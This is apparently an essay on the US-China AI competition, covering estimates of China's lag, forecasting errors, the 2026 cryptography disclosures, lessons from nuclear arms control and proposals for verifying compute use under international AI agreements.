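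CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, so it is not a neutral judge. But it committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's figure on one well-known science test to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek's scores may have been accurate but still misleading, because the model happened to do well on the tests DeepSeek reported.

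### From a good model to military power

A good AI model changes a country's chance of winning a war only if its armed forces can use it. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military would depend mainly on how well the military absorbed it. He compared a force that could not absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Outsiders find this kind of ability very hard to judge, as the Russians did with Japan's army before 1904.

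Pruet and colleagues point out that factories first used electricity only to replace their central source of mechanical power, and they think people may be using AI in a similarly limited way. A country that found a much better way to use its models could become stronger without building a data centre or releasing a new product. Pruet and colleagues also imagine AI making research on submarine detection ten times faster. This might make a rival's submarines much easier to find, but the rival would see the same data centres from space whether or not it was happening.

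The ability to break into computer systems is easier to test, and the gap between American and Chinese models looks wider on this measure. On 20 July 2026, Shen's first article on the Chinese model Kimi K3 reported that analysts thought the model could bring China to within "weeks" of the United States. Three days later, CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

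In an earlier evaluation by CAISI, DeepSeek V4 showed the same pattern, matching GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but scoring 32 percent to GPT-5.5's 71 on a set of difficult hacking problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, compared with Epoch's earlier figure of four months for general ability. These results suggest that a general index can make a rival look closer in militarily useful skills than it is. They do not show what either country's armed forces can do with unreleased models.

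Officials receive contradictory advice about what AI can do. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers."

### How far behind is China?

Published estimates of China's lag in AI range from almost nothing to about eight months. Stanford's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed," according to Business Today (2026). DW wrote in August 2026 that China had gone from up to five years behind to only a few months behind.

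| Source of the estimate | What it measured | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, average since 2023 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
| Stanford's AI Index, March 2026 | Difference between the best models' scores | 2.7 percent |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | Tests that DeepSeek reported | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | A fixed set of tests, some of them private | About 8 months |
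| Analysts quoted by Shen, July 2026 | Expected effect of Kimi K3 | "Weeks" |

The AI Index's 2.7 percent does not necessarily contradict CAISI's eight months, because a small difference in scores can represent many months of work. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, only about 6 percent less than the best American model, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached DeepSeek's level eight months earlier.

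Companies release models at irregular intervals, which also makes it hard to measure how far one model trails another. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that comparing a trailing model with the next leading model above it makes the gap look too small, while comparing it with the one below makes the gap look too large. For example, Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, a score of 139.3. That put it below OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.7 and was then five weeks old, and above o1-mini, which scored 136.6 and was a little over four months old. The gap was therefore between five weeks and about four months, and a straight line between the two OpenAI models puts it at about three months. That estimate is rough because the scores are uncertain by a couple of points either way.

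Other disagreements are real. The AI Index found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, but on Epoch's index every leading model since 2023 has been American. The widest gap Epoch measured in that period was 14 months, so anyone who still believed in 2023 or later that China was five years behind was badly wrong about the two countries' released models.

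New models keep changing how rivals compare. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that Moonshot had matched a closed American model within 93 days. On another index, Moonshot's model was still 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models.

### Forecasts that were too low

The Cold War forecasts in the National Intelligence Estimates were far too high, but recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

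Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 94 percent in September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people three hours with an 80 percent success rate. It did so in April. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

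Forecasters also misjudged AI's progress on tasks without neat answers. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5 percent when the index began in October 2025 to 15.8 percent. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. However, Todd notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic output or employment so far. They misjudged AI's capabilities more than its economic effects, and those effects may be the better guide to national power.

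Part of the explanation is that progress sped up in 2024. The best score on Epoch's index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out that September, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last, so Todd often guessed somewhere between the two rates. Todd also misread low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent on a difficult test may represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, even though it looks trivial.

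The early missile forecasts assumed that the Soviet Union would build missiles as fast as it could, but it did not. The AI companies, which were competing for customers and investors, came much closer to building as fast as they could, so the same assumption would have produced a fairly good forecast of AI. The Cold War habit of assuming the worst also pushed estimates up, while a superforecaster has no reason to prefer overestimating to underestimating.

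Todd's comparison covers the whole field rather than one country's estimate of another. If American and Chinese AI both improve twice as fast as expected, neither side necessarily gains on the other. Forecasts of the gap between the two countries matter most for a power shift, but there is much less evidence on them. Intelligence agencies keep their estimates secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those estimates have been too high or too low. Analysts who have repeatedly underestimated AI may also overcorrect, as American agencies did after Sputnik when they moved their missile forecasts to earlier dates.

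### The cryptography findings of 2026

In December 2026, the United States publicly acknowledged that American companies had made discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, but kept the details secret. Anthropic had been more open that July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with a model's help. One significantly weakened a system designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a simplified version of a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

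The new findings concerned cryptography in use today. On 2 December, three federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed the discoveries, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws...* (2026), the National Security Agency, one of the three, issued a separate notice that day calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting statements unsettled financial markets.

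Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected systems, and they said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

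A foreign government now knows that at least two American companies have models that can help find such weaknesses, and that the new post-quantum standards are not affected. It can also see that Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Switching sooner will take effort and money, so it is better evidence of real concern than a press release alone.

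But the foreign government does not know which of its own systems are vulnerable, how long the United States has known, or whether American spies are already reading its messages. It also cannot work out how quickly the models reached this level, because the companies are keeping the dates secret. Investors faced a similar problem because the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind bitcoin. Bitcoin's price rose briefly after their statement, then fell back the same afternoon.

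This is the kind of private information that Fearon expected states to hide, because it loses much of its value once a rival knows about it. A government that learned which cipher was weak would stop using that cipher. The companies do not explain their secrecy, and they may want to protect the public until everyone has switched to safer systems. That motive would fit with the official warning, from which America's rivals also learn that they should switch. But the secrecy leaves a rival equally uncertain whatever the motive.

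The secret may not last long, because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and two companies found them separately within months. A Chinese laboratory with a good enough model could find them too, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. By contrast, American analysts in 1958 could not have learned how many missiles the Soviet Union had by improving American ones. The United States might still not know, however, if a Chinese laboratory had already found the same weaknesses and said nothing.

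### Why AI may be easier to read than Soviet missiles were

American analysts in 1958 had very little direct evidence about Soviet missiles, but today anyone studying Chinese AI can download many of the leading models and run them. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4, using chips it chose and tests DeepSeek had never seen.

China cannot do the same with the best American models, because their weights are secret. But their makers sell access to the public and advertise what the models can do. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. A weapons programme would normally hide a result like that, but a company with competitors and investors has a strong reason to publish it. Customers will also soon complain if a company exaggerates what its product can do, whereas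 nobody could check Khrushchev's claim to be mass-producing missiles.

Commercial competition also discourages companies from keeping a model secret for long, since they earn nothing from customers who cannot use it. If the best models continue to reach the market within a few months, outsiders' knowledge of them will never be far out of date. Epoch's index has also risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024, so extending the trend would have given a reasonable forecast of later scores.

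Knowledge also spreads through researchers, who publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. Much of what makes one model better than another is in their heads. Delaney thinks a government with a few spies in its rival's leading AI project would have a decent idea of the project's abilities and plans. The Americans had to wait until 1961 for Penkovskiy, one man in a closed military system. Thousands of people work at the leading AI companies, and many of them could describe an unreleased model without stealing anything.

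Estimates of China's lag in AI are closer together than the missile gap estimates were. CAISI and Epoch differ by one month on the average gap between American and Chinese models, and even the extreme estimates are only months apart. Months can matter a lot in AI, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, but no serious estimate has been so wrong that it credited a country with hundreds of capable models when it had almost none.

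The case is strong for released models. Outsiders can probably judge the present quality of a rival's public AI much better than American analysts could judge the Soviet missile force in 1958. The case is weaker for military uses, because armies do not release their AI to customers. One reader replied to Delaney that even extremely capable AI would mostly look like a harmless commercial product, while its military uses would be hard to see at first and grow gradually. Similarly, the Soviet missile's performance was much easier to judge than how many would be deployed.

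Much of today's openness is also a choice that companies or governments could reverse. DW reports that Chinese companies, cut off from the best American chips, decided to concentrate on open models built with "good enough" technology. A Chinese company could withhold the weights of a model that was clearly ahead of its American competitors, or that the government considered too valuable to share. CAISI would then have to estimate the model's ability from the outside, as China already has to do with the best American models.

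## What states can show each other

A company can stop releasing its AI models at any time, so a government that wants reliable information about a rival's AI may need an agreement. Each country could accept limits and let the other check that it kept to them. Countries have done this with warships, missiles and nuclear reactors, but not often. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this rarity puzzling for the same reason Fearon found war puzzling. An arms race costs both sides money, so some agreement should leave both better off.

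Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse arms inspections because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see what their own government would need to know to attack the country they are inspecting. The usual explanation for why states don't agree to limit arms is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a country can prove it is not arming by letting foreigners look wherever they want.

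### When inspectors learn too much

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100. Without an agreement, B arms, A arms in response, and the race wastes 20, leaving A with 50 and B with 30. They could instead agree that B will not arm, and that A will get 60 and B 40.

B will keep this agreement only if inspectors are likely to catch it cheating. Suppose secret arming would be worth 80 to B if nobody noticed, and 30 if the inspectors caught it and the arms race resumed. With an 80 percent chance of getting caught, B could expect 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 from cheating, the same as it gets by complying, so B would cheat if the chance were any lower.

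But inspectors who are that thorough will also see B's air defences and command posts. If this knowledge makes a surprise attack worth 55 to A, the agreement survives, because A gets 60 by keeping it. If it makes an attack worth 75, A would rather attack, and B will foresee this and keep the inspectors out. Giving A a larger share would not help, because B can get 30 by refusing inspections and so would reject any agreement that gave A more than 70.

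Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They also prove that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the two sides could always reach an agreement, no matter how tempting cheating was, because inspectors could watch more closely until cheating stopped being worthwhile.

This result changes the explanation of war in Debs and Monteiro's model of secret arming, where the rival attacks because it cannot tell whether the target is building weapons. Coe and Vaynman point out that the target could let the rival inspect. It refuses because the rival cannot commit to not exploiting what it sees, so a commitment problem keeps the information private.

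Coe and Vaynman use this to explain Iraq's behaviour before 2003. They think Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself, rather than trying to keep Iran and his other enemies uncertain about his weapons. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate the programmes without learning how to reach him.

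The pattern of Iraqi obstruction supports this. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sensitive sites such as Saddam's palaces and that security office, whereas a ruler who only wanted to impress Iran could have obstructed inspectors anywhere. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials also discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman go further and say there would have been no war without the trade-off. That claim is less certain because it assumes American leaders invaded mainly over the weapons.

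### What past treaties could check

In July 1955, the same month that a Moscow air display alarmed American analysts, President Eisenhower met Soviet leaders in Geneva. He proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military bases and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet Union rejected this offer, known as Open Skies, as a scheme for spying.

In 1955 Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other photograph their territory from the air. American photographs would probably have ended the American scare over Soviet bombers sooner and spared both countries some of the arms-building that followed. But they would also have shown American planners where to aim and how few bombers the Soviet Union had to retaliate with. The Soviet Union would have given up more than it gained, because Americans already published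 a great deal about their own country. The United States got its photographs anyway, from U-2 flights and later from Corona satellites.

The arms agreements that worked best before the Second World War needed no inspectors. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships, which were so large and took so long to build that spies could count them. The same powers discussed limits on armies and aircraft but never agreed on any, because a country could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers and civilian aircraft factories into military ones. Only inspectors could have checked such limits, and Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard," and British officials feared that France would stop relying on Britain for protection if it learned of the shortage.

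In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but it wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers and relied on satellites to count them. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that the missiles had also changed. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads, so a photograph of a pad did not show which it was for. By the end of the decade it was putting its missiles in underground silos. Both changes probably mattered, since the silos had to look different from space launch pads and the satellites had to be good enough to see them.

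SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States and the Soviet Union both went on to add more. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so an accurate count of launchers could give a poor idea of how much damage a missile force could do.

Satellites could not reliably track the smaller missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, because their launchers could move at night. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to American factories. They settled for narrower inspections and for instruments that each revealed a single fact. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes one, a detector that measured neutrons from a missile and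 could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

Even a treaty that both sides can check lasts only as long as they want it to. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty among several treaties that the parties had already abandoned by 2023, when Russia stopped taking part in New START's transparency process. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

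### Why some technologies are harder to check

Vaynman and Volpe explain this uneven record by two features of a technology. One is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, an inspector who comes to check one weapon will learn about many other things.

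| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with few technical obstacles |
| Easy to tell apart | Widely | Warships, artillery | Limits checked from outside or by restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | Nuclear fuel production | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
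| Hard to tell apart | Widely | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some of which moved from one group to another over time, making 29 cases. Five of these were widely used and had military and civilian uses that were hard to tell apart, a combination they call the "dead zone" for arms control. The only agreement covering any of the five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

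The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it, and they feared that inspections would expose other secrets.

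Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. Yet many countries let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their plants, and an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried that inspections would allow industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

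Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Inspectors would need access to a model's inner workings to tell military from civilian AI, because the two can be so alike. Armies and companies are also likely to use AI in almost everything they do, so that access could expose weapons and trade secrets well outside what the agreement covers. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they therefore reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI."

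Their record of past agreements is less direct evidence about AI than it seems. They left out technologies that improve weapons without being weapons themselves, such as electricity and microprocessors. In the later chapter, they compare AI to electricity and say it should not be treated as a separate weapon, so their own rule would have excluded AI from the study. Their argument about what inspectors would see still makes sense, but the 29 cases do not test it.

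### A cartel to mark military AI

Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form a cartel that would make military AI recognisable rather than limit AI. Members might put a digital watermark in every military system, run these systems on separate chips or networks, and require them to reason in ways that auditors could follow. Members would supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. The cartel would be modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology and set conditions on its sale.

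Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical companies took part in the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are also large customers for AI and could choose to buy only from companies that followed the rules.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would work only if no member could keep a large advantage secret for long, if reaching a breakthrough first did not give a country the power to eliminate its rivals, and if the rules protected company secrets. They think the first two conditions are likely to hold because they expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time.

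More basically, a watermark identifies only the systems that their owners choose to mark, so a state that wanted to hide a military system would leave the watermark off. To catch it, auditors would have to examine unmarked civilian systems, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves argue that states will refuse such access. They hope that if developers build the markings in from the start, removing them later will be expensive. That might discourage some cheating, but a government would still learn much more from the cartel about its honest rivals than about its dishonest ones.

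In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe suggested that states could agree on how to behave instead of on what they may own. A ban on attacking hospitals with AI, for example, would not require anyone to inspect a model. But other countries could respond only after an attack.

### Checking compute instead

Other researchers have proposed checking how much compute a country has and what kind of work it is used for, to avoid having to determine whether an AI system is military. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and usually several months, which is harder to hide than software.

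Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two parts. A country would declare its large AI projects, and inspectors would check that the declarations were true. They would also have to check that the country had no large projects it had not declared, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The main methods would reveal different things:

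| Method | What it could show | What it would leave unknown | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Researchers have tested image software on known sites |
| Tracking chip sales | Who owns most of the chips | Where many of the chips are | Researchers have traced most chips to owners from public sources |
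| Power sensors | Roughly how much work chips do, and perhaps whether they are training a model | What the model can do | Early models and measurements |
| Devices on network cables | What data enters and leaves, or passes between chips | Work that the devices do not cover | Designs that need more development |
| Security features in chips | Which programs and data the chips used | What the model can do, unless inspectors also test it | Some features already exist, but not a system that rivals could trust |
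| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know and will tell | Projects run by a few loyal people | Other fields use them, but nobody knows how well they would work here |

#### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals and concluded that hidden chips would be the hardest part. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out on a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

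This gap is serious because DeepSeek could have trained the model underlying R1 in a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably, if its figure of 2,048 chips is right. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go further still, monitoring any group of chips as powerful as 16 H100s.

Sales records help identify who owns AI chips, but they leave gaps. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They searched only for large, visible data centres, and the ones they located hold 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million chips have no traceable owner. If a country were actively hiding its data centres, they could not rule out a secret one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

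New chips would be much easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and another, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. But Vaynman and Volpe say that AI lacks a bottleneck that would let one country control it, and they point to DeepSeek's success despite American export controls. The small number of factories limits how many chips the world can add, but it doesn't give anyone control over the chips already sold or over better ways of using them.

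#### Finding out what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the power that chips use and estimating how much work they have done. Inspectors would compare this estimate with the work the country declared, and rerun part of the declared work to see whether they got the same results. If the declared work came to only 70 percent of the estimate, the country would have to account for the rest.

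Power use may also show what kind of work a data centre is doing. A training run repeats similar steps, which can produce a regular pulse in the electricity supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study whether an inspector could detect that pulse in a whole data centre's power use when the operator claims only to be answering customers' questions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the current flowing into the chips, and cites recordings from real Nvidia H200s that include training hidden among declared customer work. These recordings go beyond theory, but a government trying to deceive a rival could put far more effort into disguising its training.

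Inspectors could also record the data going in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would intercept every connection between the centre and the outside world. The device would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out, though it would not directly stop the training. A separate system would have to judge whether the recorded activity broke the rules.

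All of these methods face a trade-off between transparency and security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a rule covering every large data centre would include those that run a government's classified networks, where foreign inspectors would be least welcome. It recommends tracking AI chips instead, since more than 80 percent of data centres' power goes to non-AI work.

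Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party trusted by both sides could avoid the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Baker and colleagues hope that secure devices could do a similar job by examining a model privately and releasing only the answer, much as the neutron detector did with missiles. But each government would have to be sure that its rival had not built into the device a hidden way to steal the model or fake the result. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible solution to every problem they found, but they expect countries could get around the chip and sensor methods until researchers make substantial progress.

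#### What compute cannot show

A government with perfect records of its rival's compute still would not know how capable the rival's AI was. DeepSeek's R1, for example, matched Grok 3 with a small fraction of the compute. Inspectors would have to test the models, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detectors used in nuclear inspections. Researchers cannot yet examine a model's internals and reach a conclusion about its dangers that all experts would accept.

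A test result could also be a military secret. If a country's AI had found a way to break its rival's codes, the rival would learn from an honest score on a codebreaking test that it should change them. The country might therefore refuse the test even if the device running it was completely secure.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and note that much smaller projects may be enough for some specialised military uses. A cap on large training runs would therefore be easier to check than a ban on AI in weapons, but it would become harder to check over time. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the cap would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to check smaller data centres, which are easier to hide.

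## Would opaque AI make war more likely?

Without inspections, the United States and China will have to keep guessing how good each other's AI is. The models of hidden strength and hidden growth suggest that this could lead to war, but writers on AI disagree about whether it would. Most of them write about artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Their definitions of AGI vary, but it would roughly match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed them.

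No state has yet gone to war to stop a rival's AI, so the evidence consists of arguments, formal models and a few games. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already fighting the United States and was not trying to keep anyone from developing AGI.

### A long wait or a fast race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in a collection written with colleagues, that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives. Governments will know that powerful AI is coming but not how close a rival is to having it. They will tend to assume the worst and build up their own capabilities, which will alarm the rival. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through repeated crises. On this view, a quick move to AGI would be safer than a slow one,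 as long as rivals could follow each other's progress through test results, the size of training runs and similar signs.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to make crises less dangerous, because governments could use it to forecast the effects of their actions. A government considering a blockade, for example, could ask it how the other country's politics would change and how likely the crisis was to escalate. But a forecast about a rival depends on facts the rival may be hiding. In another chapter, James Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably predict a war, because it would lack the necessary information and could not test its forecasts on similar past events.

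The larger problem with Kreps's argument is that speed and visibility have different effects. Visibility reduces private information, while speed shortens the period of uncertainty but also makes power shift further in any one year. In the models of hidden growth, a rising state finds it harder to compensate its rival for a fast shift than for a slow one. A declining state with full information might only become more certain that it had to attack now. A faster race would also not necessarily be more visible. Kreps accepts that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress to a secretive rival, and that China might prefer secrecy.

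Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 their safety reports described outside testing that lasted only days or weeks. The three leading developers also state in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage and Kreps seem to have very different races in mind. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away.

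Brundage describes two ways a fast race could lead to war. One is a "flash war," named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated weapons on both sides react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. The other is an attack meant to keep a rival from getting AI that could, for example, disable the attacker's nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to set up hotlines and learn how to avoid a nuclear war. AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, and a government might feel it had to strike before it knew enough.

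Brundage's evidence of cut corners concerns companies and their products, and is of little use for predicting when a government would attack. A flash war could start without either side misjudging the other's strength. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another chapter, thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, although no past army relied on automated systems like these. On preventive attack, Brundage and Kreps agree that a government is more dangerous when it cannot tell how close its rival is. They disagree about whether more time would help. Brundage wants governments to use it to agree on safety standards and ways to check that they are met. If governments did not do this, a slower race would only prolong the uncertainty that Kreps fears.

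Visible progress could also make companies less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, but precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it has taken, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

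Suppose there are two teams, and each one's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Complete safety costs a team 1 point of speed, and each team thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. The risk then depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Average chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's skill | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% |

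A team that knows nothing about either side's skill does best by being careful, because winning is worth little if its AI causes a disaster. A team that knows its rival is just behind risks losing the race if it slows down. The model concerns accidents rather than war, and its teams cannot attack each other or agree on rules. But it is a problem for Kreps's proposal, because openness that reassured governments could also show companies how far they would have to cut precautions to stay ahead.

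### What leaders would have to believe

Mueller argues that the pace of AI progress matters less for peace than what leaders believe about it. An AI race could cause a war only if it gave some leader a motive to attack and that leader decided the attack was worth the risk of retaliation. Mueller thinks writers on AI often concentrate on the motive and neglect deterrence, which usually works. Leaders might also lack the motive. China, for example, might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, and then copy their research and try to put it to use faster. An attack would then damage the research China hoped to copy.

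Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, looked at three scenarios in which the prospect of AGI might tempt a state to start a war. They concluded that the probability was low in absolute terms. A later version of their paper, which the newsletter Import AI quotes, identifies the beliefs that would make an attack most likely. Each corresponds to something in the models of hidden growth:

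| What leaders expect from AGI | Why it would make an attack more tempting |
|---|---|
| Explosive economic growth | The leading state could soon outspend its rival on everything, including arms |
| Decisive military advantages | The rival's chance of winning a later war would fall steeply |
| Rapid change | The leading state would have little time to compensate its rival |
| A lasting advantage for whoever gets there first | The rival could not expect to recover by waiting |

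These beliefs matter most in combination. A decisive military advantage that lasted four months would be much less frightening than a permanent one, because the leading state would have little time to use it. So far, the measured gaps between American and Chinese models have mostly been months long, which is little evidence that a lead would last. People who expect a lasting lead usually argue that AI will take over AI research, so that a small lead grows into a large one.

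Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion about preventive attacks generally. A state preserving a monopoly faces a choice like the one in Bas and Coe's model, in which a state with a new weapon decides whether to attack before its rival gets it too. If AGI brought a large military advantage, the state that had it could expect to lose less by fighting than a state trying to prevent the monopoly. But the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union.

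Secrecy would make a monopoly on AGI harder to recognise. A government that did not know what was in its rival's laboratories could not be sure that it alone had AGI, or how long its monopoly would last. It might miss its chance to attack, or it might attack a country that already had AGI and could hit back.

If beliefs matter this much, what officials hear about AI could affect the risk of war. Import AI describes a trap for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare for it, but could also persuade them that they need to attack a rival. Mueller recommends that the United States avoid overselling the military potential of AGI, but admits that the government has less influence over such beliefs than companies trying to attract investors have.

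In the game Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. This is some evidence that people who take such a future seriously are tempted to attack. But the game is about transformative AI, so its players start with some of the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous, and they risk nothing by attacking.

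### Deterrence by sabotage

Delaney applies Fearon's two explanations of war to superintelligence and worries more about the commitment problem than about private information. The only country with superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage," becoming so strong that no other country could hold it to its promises. Delaney puts the chance of this at more than 50 percent. Other countries might happily accept a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee to leave them alone and share the benefits, but the rival has no way to guarantee this. Better information might therefore fail to calm a country that was behind, and could worry it more by showing how far behind it was.

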